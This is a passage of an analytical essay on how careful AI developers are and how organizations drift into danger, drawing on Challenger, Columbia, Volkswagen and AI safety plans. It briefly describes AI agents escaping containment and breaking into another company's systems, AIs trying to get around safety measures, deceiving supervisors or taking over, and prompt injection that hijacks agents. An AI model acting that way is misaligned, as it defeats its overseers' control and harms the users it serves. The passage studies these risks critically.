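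The company would also need good timing. Karnofsky compares careful developers to people racing through a minefield. The developers have to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower them, but slowly enough that they don't cause the disaster themselves. One reader replied that every AI company could consider itself the careful one and use that to justify going faster, and that such a company might not know when to stop. This is a good objection, because a company's confidence in its own care is poor evidence that it is careful.

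Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI) largely assumes that the developer will be careful. The plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines AGI as AI that can match or outdo 99 percent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It identifies four areas of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrates on the first two.

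The "mistakes" in this list are the AI's, not the developer's. For example, an AI running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. Shah and colleagues leave such mistakes aside because they expect testing and other standard engineering practices to prevent the worst of them, just as these practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They also leave aside structural risks, which come from interactions among many people, organizations and AI systems, and which they attribute to factors like incentives and culture.

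A developer's own negligence does not fit well into any of the four areas. If one company skips a known test, the harm is not structural by Shah and colleagues' definition, because one person, or one system's safety controls, could have prevented it. The harm would probably be classified under misuse, misalignment or mistakes, and the classification would not show that the company had skipped the test. Shah and colleagues' confidence in standard engineering also depends on somebody doing it. They say that technical solutions are only half of the picture, and they warn of a "race to the bottom on safety". A technical plan can reasonably concentrate on what a competent company should do, but this one does not show how likely companies are to do it.

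| Argument | How careful are the developers? | What would more care change? |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | They work hard on everyday safety but take only basic steps against takeover | Possibly the outcome, a question she leaves for later work |
| Carlsmith | Unspecified, but someone deploys a system that looks better than it is | Fewer dangerous systems might reach deployment |
| Karnofsky's success stories | A leading company and a monitoring organization make many good choices | The stories depend on this care |
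| Shah and colleagues | Competent enough to carry out the plan and follow standard practice | The plan already assumes it |

### Planning for less responsible companies

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks too much safety planning assumes a responsible developer with a comfortable lead over its rivals. In January 2025 he described four "regimes", or levels of effort and willingness a developer might bring to reducing the risk of misalignment.

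The "safety case" regime is the most careful. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Shlegeris usually takes this regime to mean that the developer wants less than a 1 percent chance of its AIs escaping in their first year of use, and less than 5 percent even if the AIs try pretty hard to get around its safety measures. If every developer were this careful, the overall risk would be small, but he thinks competition will probably prevent that much caution.

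A "rushed reasonable developer" is willing to take precautions but is in too much of a hurry to take them carefully or err on the side of caution. A "rushed unreasonable developer" is bad at safety work and unwilling to put much effort into it. In the "existential war" regime, the developer is fighting an enemy and would mind an AI takeover no more than defeat.

An unreasonable developer that leaves out precautions is clearly negligent. A reasonable developer that leaves them out because it is rushed is harder to judge, because being in a hurry is partly a choice. If a much more dangerous rival is about to build the same technology, hurrying might be the safest thing to do. If the developer only stands to lose customers, leaving out precautions looks like negligence, or recklessness if its managers understand the danger. In an existential war, the developer may know the risk and believe that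 the war justifies it, so people will disagree about whether the developer is reckless.

Shlegeris's example of the unreasonable developer is a company that talks about AI risk in public but does not take misalignment very seriously. About ten of its employees are really worried about it, and he sometimes imagines them having 3 percent of the company's computing power. He finds a situation like this "scarily plausible". The company might be the clear leader in AI or one of several with similar abilities. If there are several, he thinks at least some of them would very likely be this careless.

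Some of the researchers who replied thought even this was too hopeful. One guessed that the ten employees would get closer to 0.3 percent of the computing power, and said almost every useful safety measure makes somebody else's work harder. So even a measure that burdens the company very little overall may never be adopted, because it annoys a busy team whose manager doesn't see the point of it.

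### How much difference effort might make

Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, has estimated how much difference effort might make. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes plans for different amounts of political will. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work while AI improves slowly and under control. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years for this work. In Plan C, a leading AI company spends its lead of two to nine months on safety, then hands the work over to AI systems that it hopes it can trust. In Plan D, a small team works on safety inside a company that gives it little support. Plan E covers the case where there is almost no political will and almost nobody is making a dedicated effort.

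According to an AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's post, the estimated risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. If these figures are about right, most of the risk under Plan E is avoidable. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, expect careful companies to fail almost as often as careless ones. Greenblatt's figures are one researcher's judgments, however, and there are no past AI takeovers to check them against.

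The gap of 68 percentage points also reflects more than differences in care. In Plan A, governments cooperate, and people have a decade to work and are willing to use it well. A company in Plan C might be just as diligent as one in Plan A and still face a higher risk, because it has months instead of years and no government has slowed its rivals. To isolate the effect of care, we would have to compare a diligent company and a careless one with the same lead and the same laws. Plans C and D come closest, since both mostly concern what happens inside companies, but they also differ in how much time people have.

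Time and care are also hard to separate. A company with a nine-month lead can use it to work on safety or to make its AI more capable, so the lead does much more for safety if the company cares about the risk. And a company may have a short lead because it has already decided to race. Greenblatt thinks that people should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, and that a lot depends on the leaders and staff of AI companies.

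People have also continued to plan for responsible companies. A later roadmap, which someone else summarized in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, describes what a "responsible frontier AI company" should ideally do in a Plan C scenario. Such work is still useful because a less responsible company can borrow the easier parts. Shlegeris objected to the balance of effort and wanted more people to work on the worse cases.

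### Whether carelessness today predicts carelessness later

Greenblatt's figures make it important to know which companies will be careless. Amodei thinks some AI companies already have been, and in his essay he accuses them of "a disturbing negligence towards the sexualization of children in today's models". This makes him doubt that they will be willing or able to deal with "autonomy risks", his term for the danger that AI systems act on their own against people. He adds that the worst companies can endanger everyone even if the best ones have excellent practices, and he believes that legislation is the only solution.

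There is a good argument for his inference. Sexual material involving children is one of the most obvious harms that an AI product could cause. Almost everyone condemns it, and victims, journalists and prosecutors can all discover it. A company that neglects this harm despite that pressure has even less reason to guard against a danger that no customer has ever seen. Preventing the two harms also takes some of the same skills, such as training a model to refuse requests and monitoring it after release. That could explain why Amodei doubts these companies' ability as well as their willingness.

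But a company that is careless about what its models produce could still be careful about losing control of them. Its leaders might see limits on output as censorship and still fear an AI takeover, which would threaten them too. Different teams might handle the two problems. The company might also have done badly at limiting output because it was small and new, and improve as it grew.

Amodei states his inference as a doubt and gives no figures to support it. A proper test would compare how well each company handled present harms with how seriously it later prepared for an AI takeover. With so few leading developers, one or two exceptions could change the result. Researchers would also have to decide in advance which present harms to count.

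That choice matters because Amodei runs one of the companies, and someone who chose a different present harm might rank them differently. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO's Technological Adolescence* observes that he portrays Anthropic as the "honest broker" among negligent rivals. His stake in the comparison is a reason to check it, but not to dismiss it.

A bad record on present harms is some evidence that a company will neglect larger dangers, but a good record is much weaker evidence that it will address them, since it may show only that the company wants to stay in business. Cotra points out that companies have to solve many everyday safety problems before they can sell a model at all, because customers do not want one that insults people or deletes their code. In her scenario, Magma does this work well and Alex still takes over. Amodei's broader worry does not depend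 on ranking every company correctly. If he is right that the worst company can endanger everyone, the inference from a bad record only has to hold for one company.

### Success without dignity

Although Karnofsky's success stories depend on many good choices, he thinks the world might avoid disaster without them. He calls this "success without dignity", where dignity roughly means facing the danger competently and seriously. In a 2023 essay, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover at more than 10 percent even if the groups working on the problem did not grow and made no surprising discoveries. By July 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, he gave roughly even odds of things going well even if people remained reckless, though he still thought they were taking far more risk than they should.

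Karnofsky's argument starts with AI systems that are about as capable as people, which might be fairly easy to control. A model that has learned from a huge amount of human writing probably already understands what it means to do what a supervisor wants, and a little more training might be enough to make it do so. A system with only human ability might also be unable to deceive supervisors who made some basic checks. But Karnofsky thinks the problem could also be extremely hard, and that nobody knows enough to be confident either way.

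If the first systems behaved well, people could put them to work on making later ones safe. Even a few months of this might produce "millions of person-years" of research on AI goals, security and ways of detecting danger. This could work even if some companies didn't take part, because the AI systems of the more responsible companies could find and stop dangerous ones built elsewhere. Karnofsky says that the good side has usually won when it had 90 percent of the resources. He finds it plausible that a badly run effort with large gaps in its precautions may still work, because he thinks most successful human projects look terrible from up close.

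Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a critical reply to Amodei, gives luck much less credit. He writes that if powerful AI does not get out of control, "it will be because we acted wisely and stopped it from happening". One reader of Karnofsky's essay made the related objection that inventors of important technologies have almost never shown much foresight about long-term effects. Social media companies, for example, made little effort to keep their products from changing society for the worse.

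Karnofsky's argument can hold even if companies lack foresight, but it depends on more good conduct than its name suggests. Some of the "luck" he describes is companies taking precautions for reasons other than preventing catastrophe. They might attack their own models to look for weaknesses because they fear lawsuits, or check answers more accurately because customers want reliable products. So he is partly arguing that careless companies will leave out fewer precautions than people fear, which doesn't show that the precautions are unnecessary.

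If the first human-level AI systems turned out to be safe by luck, people could use them to do a great deal of safety research in the following months, but somebody would still have to decide to do it. A company in a hurry could instead use them to build a more capable model. Karnofsky thinks safety research would not have to keep up with this for long to get a good outcome, since a clear demonstration of danger might persuade governments to act, or researchers might find a cheap solution that everyone could use. That seems possible, but a careless company would make it less likely by leaving less time for either to happen.

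One of Karnofsky's original reasons for hope has also weakened. In 2023 he noted that leading models learned mostly by predicting text, with only a tiny amount of reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model for its results. He considered this relatively safe because it gave models few chances to earn rewards by deceiving people, but he guessed that the situation would get worse. AI companies have since used much more reinforcement learning, including on long tasks where nobody approves each step. Karnofsky still became more hopeful over the same period, even though he thought people were handling the problem with less dignity than before.

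Neither Karnofsky nor Greenblatt thinks that carelessness makes disaster certain. Greenblatt estimates a 25 percent chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan E, in which almost nobody is trying to prevent one, and Karnofsky gives a reckless world better odds. Precautions would still be very valuable on either estimate. But it would be hard to tell from a good outcome whether a company had been careful or lucky, and a lucky company might well decide that it had never needed the precautions it left out.

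## The view that organizations drift into danger without wrongdoing

For several years in the early 1980s, hot gas repeatedly damaged the O-rings, rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. Every shuttle returned safely, and NASA wrongly concluded that the damage was an acceptable risk. On January 28, 1986, the seals failed, and the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

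*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, argues that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct. On her account, people at NASA followed their own rules and gradually came to see a dangerous flaw as normal. This was the original case of the normalization of deviance. Vaughan had picked *Challenger* as an example of misconduct by an organization. Investigators had learned that engineers opposed the launch the night before, and she at first thought NASA's managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She spent most of a decade on the book and came to a different conclusion. If people at an AI company also come to see dangerous flaws as normal, the company could cause a catastrophe even though everyone there was doing what their colleagues considered good work.

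### How NASA came to accept the damage

Engineers could not observe the O-rings during a flight, so they had to wait until a shuttle returned to work out what had gone wrong and try to fix it, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) reports that engineers had found erosion of the main O-rings on 14 of the 24 missions before *Challenger*, including nine of the last ten.

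Vaughan reconstructed how NASA dealt with this damage from its own records and from interviews that government investigators had carried out. She found that NASA went through the same five steps again and again:

1. Engineers found unexpected damage and treated it as a possible danger.
2. NASA officially recorded the danger.
3. Engineers studied the damage and what had caused it.
4. Managers and engineers officially accepted the risk.
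5. The shuttle flew again.

Vaughan (2004) explains in *Theorizing disaster* that the first decision to accept erosion set a numerical standard, which became a precedent once the next mission succeeded. Engineers then compared new damage with the latest standard instead of the original one, so the amount they tolerated could grow gradually without anyone deciding to accept extensive damage.

The evidence also looked less alarming at the time than it does now. Vaughan says in *System Effects* that flights with little or no damage often followed a bad one, so the latest repair seemed to have worked. Some of the worst damage came from unusual circumstances that nobody expected to recur. Once erosion had become common, engineers took it as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted.

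Money and deadlines discouraged a closer look at the O-rings. The White House and Congress had cut NASA's budget at the start of the shuttle program, and the agency tried to secure its funding by launching often and cheaply. A manager on the booster project told Vaughan that he had spent far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If the parachutes failed, an expensive booster sank, whereas eroded O-rings "didn't have serious economic consequences".

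NASA had a formal four-level review before each launch. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, the presentation had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and the doubts and contradictory data had disappeared. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. The way NASA divided up its work hid how serious the erosion was, even though everyone knew about it.

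On the night before the Challenger launch, the forecast was for temperatures below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Leaders on the conference call wanted proof that the cold was dangerous, and the engineers had too little test data to provide it. This reversed the earlier burden of proof, which had required engineers to show that a launch was safe. Thiokol's managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

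One of the managers responsible for the boosters later said they had expected to take "essentially the same risk" as on every flight since the first erosion. But the earlier flights were a poor guide, because no shuttle had ever launched in such cold.

### Why Vaughan rejected the idea of a gamble

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that NASA and Thiokol failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. One commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, accused NASA of playing Russian roulette. The commissioners were especially angry about a "launch constraint" NASA placed on the boosters in July 1985, after hot gas damaged a backup seal. The manager in charge waived the constraint before each later flight, which the commissioners took to mean that he had ignored it.

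Vaughan found that the commissioners had misunderstood NASA's language. A launch constraint required an extra review but did not forbid a launch, and a waiver was the signed record that engineers had completed the review and justified an exception. Feynman had been shocked to see the words "acceptable risk" on the charts for the boosters. Vaughan found that the charts for other parts of the shuttle used them too, because NASA had decided before the first flight that some risk would always remain. She also examined the three most controversial cases of alleged rule-breaking and found that NASA's rules had allowed all of them.

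She also found less conflict between managers and engineers than the Commission had described. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch had themselves written the earlier analyses that accepted the erosion. Fifteen working engineers took part in the conference call, but the Commission took public testimony only from the seven who opposed the launch. NASA had also shown that it was willing to delay launches. It had already delayed *Challenger* three times, and the same booster engineers had once obtained a two-month delay. Vaughan therefore rejected the "amoral calculator" model, in which managers break safety rules whenever they expect to gain by it.

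Vaughan's evidence is strong for the years before the accident, when nearly everyone seems to have believed that the boosters were safe enough. It is weaker for the night before the launch, when several engineers explained why this launch was different. She thinks the same habits explain the decision to launch, because people at NASA were expected to back their claims with numbers and obey rank. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was not "of that grade structure". Still, the people who overruled the engineers had heard a specific warning, so they were closer to gamblers than people who had never heard one.

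Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who had objected most strongly to the launch, disliked her account for another reason. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, because a theory that attributes the launch decision to culture also has to explain why some people in that culture tried to stop it.

### Related theories

Other researchers had already looked for the causes of disasters in how organizations normally work. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), Barry Turner described "failures of foresight", in which people overlook early warnings because of what their culture has taught them about hazards. Turner's theory is the closest to Vaughan's, but Vaughan describes in more detail how people explain the warnings away.

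In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and affect each other quickly. At Three Mile Island, for example, a maintenance tag covered the lights that would have shown operators that a valve was closed. Such accidents don't require years of drift and could happen at a well-run plant on an ordinary day, which makes Perrow's original theory more pessimistic than Vaughan's. In his later work he emphasized failures by executives more, and he argued that the 2008 financial crisis was not a normal accident because powerful people had seen the dangers and carried on.

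Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) describes how an organization under competitive pressure makes a series of small adaptations, each making the next easier to justify, until it is operating at the edge of safety.

### Columbia and the lessons of Challenger

At the end of her 1996 book, Vaughan predicted another accident, because NASA was again short of money. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way home, killing another crew of seven.

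A large piece of foam insulation came off the shuttle's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour. Engineers who saw the strike on film asked for satellite pictures of the damage. Managers refused because they had decided, without adequate data, that the wing would need only routine repairs after landing. Sixteen days after launch, hot gas entered the hole left by the foam and melted the inside of the wing. Vaughan (2006) notes in *NASA Revisited* that foam had hit the shuttle on every mission. Soon after the accident, the program's manager held up a piece of foam, doubted that it could be to blame, and said of the earlier strikes, "We were comfortable with it."

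NASA had tried to learn from *Challenger*. It transferred the managers responsible or let them retire early, included engineers at every level of the launch review, and set up a new safety office. But the office never got the direct authority over safety that the Commission had asked for, and the programs that safety staff at NASA's centers were supposed to check still funded them. Further budget cuts then reduced the number of safety staff. The *Columbia* investigators had come to expect this, and Warwick, reporting on their findings in *Flight International*, quotes them as having "no confidence" that renewed vigilance alone would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years.

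The investigators concluded that the two accidents had very similar organizational causes. This supports Vaughan's theory, though not independently, because she joined the investigation's staff and wrote a chapter of its report. The investigators also found that an informal chain of command had grown up outside NASA's rules before *Columbia*, an important difference from the earlier accident. This time, therefore, the people involved were not just following procedure.

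Vaughan's prediction is better evidence, since she made it seven years in advance. But she gave no date or technical cause, and anyone might have expected an experimental spacecraft with 60,000 parts to fail again eventually. NASA's records also provide some evidence. Sedlar and colleagues describe a study by Dillon and others, who found that reports of anomalies declined in the years before each accident. Dillon and her co-authors think that engineers had stopped regarding some problems as worth reporting, but successful repairs could also explain some of the decline.

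### Four mechanisms in AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (September 2026), Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the same kind of drift. They believe theirs is the first sustained attempt to apply the idea to these companies. They draw four mechanisms from *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and say all four are already operating in AI development. The evidence is better for some of these mechanisms than for others.

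The first is production pressure. A handful of companies are racing one another, as are the United States and China, so safety work that might delay a release becomes an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues say the burden of proof has reversed, as it did at NASA, so that people who want caution now have to prove that it is needed. The pressure on companies is plausible, but for the reversal itself Barkett and colleagues cite four works on AI and competition, three of them from 2018 or earlier, and do not describe any release meeting at which it happened.

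They also say that past success gives companies false assurance. When a model scores well on standard tests and causes no disaster after release, companies take this as evidence that both the model and the tests are good. Each uneventful release then makes it harder to argue for stricter standards next time, even though the next model is more capable. In their main example, from July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that the containment was inadequate, but to show false assurance, they would also need evidence that OpenAI had trusted its containment because earlier tests had gone well.

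The evidence offered for structural secrecy is that several safety researchers have left AI companies and complained publicly that products came first. These complaints may well be accurate, but they fit the theory badly. At NASA, the people at the top did not understand how serious the problem was. When the head of a safety team resigns after arguing with the company's leaders, the leaders have probably heard the warning and either disagreed with it or cared more about something else.

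Barkett and colleagues think the fourth mechanism, the erosion of independent oversight, may be the most advanced. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed. This is the best supported of the four claims because anyone can confirm much of it from the companies' published policies. But "erosion" is an odd word for AI's situation. Aviation had a strong regulator that came to rely too much on Boeing, while AI has never had an equivalent, as Barkett and colleagues recognize when they call its governance "embryonic".

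It is also hard to say what AI companies are deviating from, because they are still working out what counts as safe. NASA had recorded how much erosion it would accept, so Vaughan could follow the number as it rose. Barkett and colleagues reply that the lack of an established standard makes matters worse, because bad practice can become the standard without looking like a departure from one. That could be true, but it also makes the theory harder to test.

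They acknowledge these limits, writing that "consistency is not proof" and accepting that the resignations and the changes to safety policies could also come from companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To distinguish learning from drift, they suggest comparing successive versions of each company's policy. A company that is learning would change its policy after discovering something about safety, while a company that is drifting would loosen its policy after a rival does something. They leave this comparison to future research.

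Even a clear result might not distinguish drift from deliberate misconduct. Before she studied *Challenger*, Vaughan had developed a theory that organizations break the law when competition creates pressure to do so, their structure creates opportunities, and regulators fail to stop them. She later concluded that NASA had made an honest mistake, but found that the case still fitted this theory closely. If the same conditions lead to both crime and honest mistakes, we cannot tell which to expect at an AI company where we find them.

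### AI agents and known weaknesses

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes and discusses a narrower example from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. It concerns AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, for example by sending email or running code. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads, and the agent may follow those instructions instead of the user's. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

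Companies know that language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when someone is trying to mislead them. Rehberger says more and more products nevertheless let a model's output trigger important actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies relax, and some stop asking a person to check because "it worked last time". He thinks they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. Willison had worried about this for some time, and wonders whether anyone will care before an attack does serious economic damage that makes headlines.

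The pattern Rehberger describes is probably a better match for *Challenger* than anything in Barkett and colleagues' paper. Experts agree that the specific flaw is real, and users can see companies giving agents more freedom. There is also a sensible standard, which is not to let untrusted text control anything important. But Rehberger is reporting what he has observed, and he has no equivalent of NASA's records to show whether the people who removed a human check believed the danger had passed or simply wanted a more convenient product.

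"Drift" may be too kind a word if an organization knew the danger was still there. A company that gives an agent access to people's bank accounts while knowing that strangers can hijack the agent may be reckless, even if many of its competitors do the same.

### Cases chosen because they failed

Researchers usually look for drift after a disaster, so they learn much more about organizations that failed than about similar ones that did not. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the process works but not how often it ends in disaster. Production pressure and past success are found in almost every business. If most organizations with all four mechanisms never have a catastrophe, finding the mechanisms at an AI company should worry us less.

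More than 700 shuttle parts had the same danger rating as the boosters, and NASA's engineers accepted anomalies in many parts of the shuttle. Only two of these accepted anomalies destroyed a shuttle. People who read the O-ring records today can easily see how the problem led to the Challenger accident, but an engineer in 1985 would have seen it as one problem among many. Vaughan criticized the Commission for this kind of hindsight. She carefully reconstructed what people knew at the time, but she too studied the O-rings because they were the part that failed.

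Barkett and colleagues cite a review by Sedlar and colleagues to argue that the pattern is general. They say its 33 studies provide consistent evidence of these dynamics in every industry examined, including oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The review cannot show this, because Sedlar and colleagues searched for papers that used phrases such as "normalization of deviance" and excluded any that did not discuss the idea. Such a search would find normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, even if the pattern were not general.

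The studies are also limited. Sedlar and colleagues classify 13 of the 33 as conceptual papers, including the only one on nuclear power, and most of the rest are case studies, interviews or reviews of incident reports. Sedlar and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies and call their own conclusions preliminary. The seven recurring themes they identify include production pressure and a lack of bad consequences, but not structural secrecy or weak regulators.

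The review can show that researchers in very different fields find the idea useful, and it can suggest details to investigate. In one interview study, experienced pilots said they had grown used to the risks of flying in bad weather, and they took more risks than beginners did. Several papers also warn that a new safeguard can make people feel protected and encourage them to cut corners elsewhere. That would matter for AI companies, which often justify releasing a more capable model by pointing to its new safeguards.

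### Organizations that did not drift

Some organizations run dangerous systems for decades with very few disasters. Researchers call these high-reliability organizations and usually cite aircraft carriers, nuclear plants and air traffic control as examples. *Organizational Risks*, a chapter of a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, describes their habits. They worry constantly about failure, and so don't treat an uneventful year as proof of safety. They also study every near miss, encourage staff to report mistakes, and rehearse their response to surprises.

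After three books on how things go wrong, Vaughan spent years studying air traffic control, which she calls her "negative case" (Vaughan, 2024) because controllers mostly get it right. They work under heavy time pressure in a large bureaucracy, so these conditions alone cannot make disaster inevitable.

Researchers chose the high-reliability organizations because they had succeeded, but an organization might have a good record because of its habits, because its technology tolerates mistakes, or because it has been lucky so far. NASA had 24 successful shuttle flights before the *Challenger* disaster, and some visitors during those years might have admired its long reviews and careful paperwork.

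It is also unclear how well AI companies could copy these habits. Air traffic controllers handle the same kind of task every day and find out within minutes when two planes have come too close. An AI company changes its product every few months and may not recognize a near miss. *Organizational Risks* still recommends the habits, but says they will not solve every problem and that AI companies will also need new ones.

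### Whether drift excuses anyone

Barkett and colleagues say that organizations can drift toward failure "not through negligence or malice", and Vaughan attributes the *Challenger* disaster to a mistake rather than misconduct. They are right that such failures don't require anyone to intend harm, but people acting in good faith can still be negligent.

The decision to launch *Challenger* was probably negligent. Since December 1982, NASA had listed the O-rings as a part that had no backup and could destroy the shuttle if it failed. Engineers had warned about the cold, and waiting for a warmer day would have done minor harm compared with the loss of seven lives. The Commission also found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the conference call. *Organizational Risks* seems right to use the accident as an example of "organizational negligence".

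Vaughan could reply that this judgment relies on hindsight, and that NASA could not have grounded the shuttle over each of the 700 parts with the same rating. This is a reasonable defense of the earlier decisions, each of which rested on an engineering analysis. It works less well for the decision made the night before the launch, because by then the engineers had identified a specific seal, a cause and a temperature below which they did not want to fly. Vaughan's finding that NASA followed its rules does not show that it took reasonable care, because following an unsound rule can be negligent.

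Her account is more useful for deciding who was at fault. A junior engineer who trusted the official analysis might have taken all the care anyone could ask of him, while his organization did not. Some of the responsibility also lies with people who had no part in the engineering. The *Columbia* investigators wanted the White House and Congress to accept their share, because both had demanded more flights than their funding could safely support.

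An AI company that never checks for this kind of drift has a weaker excuse than NASA had in 1986, when nobody had described it in detail. Barkett and colleagues point out that the AI industry knows far more about its risks than NASA or Boeing did at a similar stage, and that some companies discuss these risks constantly in public. Although they do not think this awareness will prevent drift while the pressures behind it remain, it does make drift easier to foresee.

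## The view that developers foresee the harm and accept it

Some critics of AI companies think the companies' leaders knowingly risk people's lives for money or influence. These leaders have said in public that their technology could cause a catastrophe, but they continue to develop it. If the critics are right, learning more about the danger would not make the leaders much more careful. In Vaughan's account of the *Challenger* disaster, by contrast, nobody at NASA weighed the crew's lives against the launch schedule.

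### A profitable practice that nobody stops

Critch and Russell argue that willful indifference makes unintended harms from AI more likely. In their story, a fictional technology company called X-corp uses automated A/B testing to attract more users. The system tests different versions of a product on users and keeps whichever does better. It learns to make users create problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve, so each new user gives other people a reason to join. The company grows quickly and makes a lot of money.

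Some employees complain that X-corp has no adequate way to check whether all this benefits its users, but the company keeps putting off any change to a profitable strategy. One of them manages to bring in an outside nonprofit to do an ethics audit, but the auditors cannot understand the testing system. No law requires X-corp to make it intelligible, and opponents of the audit argue that no existing technology could. The auditors find no fault, and X-corp goes on expanding and harming its users.

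The story is invented, so it is not evidence that companies behave like this, but it shows how indifference could lead to harm without anyone wanting to hurt people. X-corp's executives may not even know about the harm. Their employees have told them that the checks are inadequate, which is not quite the same as telling them that the product is hurting people. If the executives put off better checks because they were fairly sure what the checks would find, the *Model Penal Code* would come close to treating them as knowing about the harm. If they were just busy, they were negligent. An outsider would struggle to tell which explanation was true, and some of the executives might struggle too.

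Critch and Russell think such a company is unlikely to reform unless it faces some chance of exposure or outside intervention. X-corp's opaque system protects it from both, so the company has a reason to keep the system opaque. This is partly why they want AI systems whose decisions people can interpret, which would give indifferent creators fewer opportunities to "look the other way".

### The amoral calculator and two alternatives

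A company like X-corp fits the popular picture of the amoral calculator, which breaks a safety rule whenever it expects to gain more than it would lose in penalties. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million, and a company that skips it has a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined $50 million. The expected fine is only $5 million, so the amoral calculator skips the precaution. In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), Vaughan says that weighing costs and benefits becomes amoral when self-interest, money or politics distorts it and intentional wrongdoing or harm results.

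The political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz thought calculation was only one of three reasons why companies break the law. In the late 1970s they interviewed American inspectors and managers in industries that included steel, oil refining and nursing homes. Some companies did seem to calculate. Others were like political citizens, who generally obey the law but resist rules they consider unreasonable. Still others were incompetent, and broke rules because their managers did not understand them or did not supervise people properly.

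Kagan and Scholz did not claim that their sample was representative, but one of their examples is hard to explain by calculation alone. Inspectors visited three California refineries almost every day. All three had about the same chance of getting caught, yet their violation rates differed greatly.

Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, similarly notes that American workplaces became safer after federal inspectors fined them, but that the size of the fine made little difference. An amoral calculator would respond more to a larger fine. Scholz argues that inspections draw managers' attention to dangers they have overlooked, which they then fix because accidents are expensive. Busy managers deal with whatever seems most urgent, so they are especially likely to miss dangers that are rare but very costly, of which an AI catastrophe would be an extreme example.

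However, the fines in Scholz's research were tiny, so the result may be weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake. Scholz still thinks the simple model works where the law is clear and penalties are the main reason to obey it. *Building Better Compliance* suggests that more companies will resist the law when violations are hard to detect and compliance is especially expensive. Both conditions could apply to AI safety rules, because outsiders can see little of how a company tests its models, and the company could lose its lead if it is delayed.

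### Volkswagen

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting its diesel cars with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, where some cars produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

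Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges in 2017 and agreed to a statement of facts with prosecutors. According to the statement, supervisors realized in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that would both meet new American emissions limits and sell well, so they had engineers develop software to cheat the emissions tests. Some engineers objected. A more senior manager heard the arguments, decided to go ahead and told those present not to get caught. When American regulators began asking in 2014 why the cars polluted so much more on the road than in tests, employees misled them for more than a year. About 40 people later destroyed documents.

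Volkswagen's is the closest of the three cases to amoral calculation. The people involved knew the rule, understood how the software broke it and expected to profit. They may also have thought the company could survive being caught. In 1998, seven truck-engine makers settled similar accusations for about $1 billion, of which only $83 million was civil penalties. But the cheating eventually cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion, so anyone who weighed the risk badly misjudged it.

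It is less clear how many senior people knew, or whether those who knew thought the pollution would kill anyone. Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive, resigned in 2015 and has denied wrongdoing. That year, Steven Barrett and colleagues at MIT and Harvard estimated that the extra pollution would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States. The harm was probably easier to accept because nobody could identify the victims.

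### The Ford Pinto

The Ford Pinto, a small car that went on sale in 1970, is a famous example of a company weighing lives against money. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a collision from behind could rupture it and start a fire. In 1977 the journalist Mark Dowie published a Ford memo in *Mother Jones* that compared the cost of preventing such fires with the benefit. By Ford's estimate, an $11 improvement to 12.5 million vehicles would cost about $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths, valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns and the loss of 2,100 vehicles, for a total benefit of $49.5 million.

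The memo was real, but most people misunderstand it. The law professor Gary Schwartz explained in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) that Ford wrote it in 1973 for federal regulators, who were considering a rule about fuel leaks in rollovers. The figures covered every American manufacturer's cars and light trucks, and the value of a life came from the regulators. The memo could not have guided the Pinto's design, since the car had already been on sale for three years.

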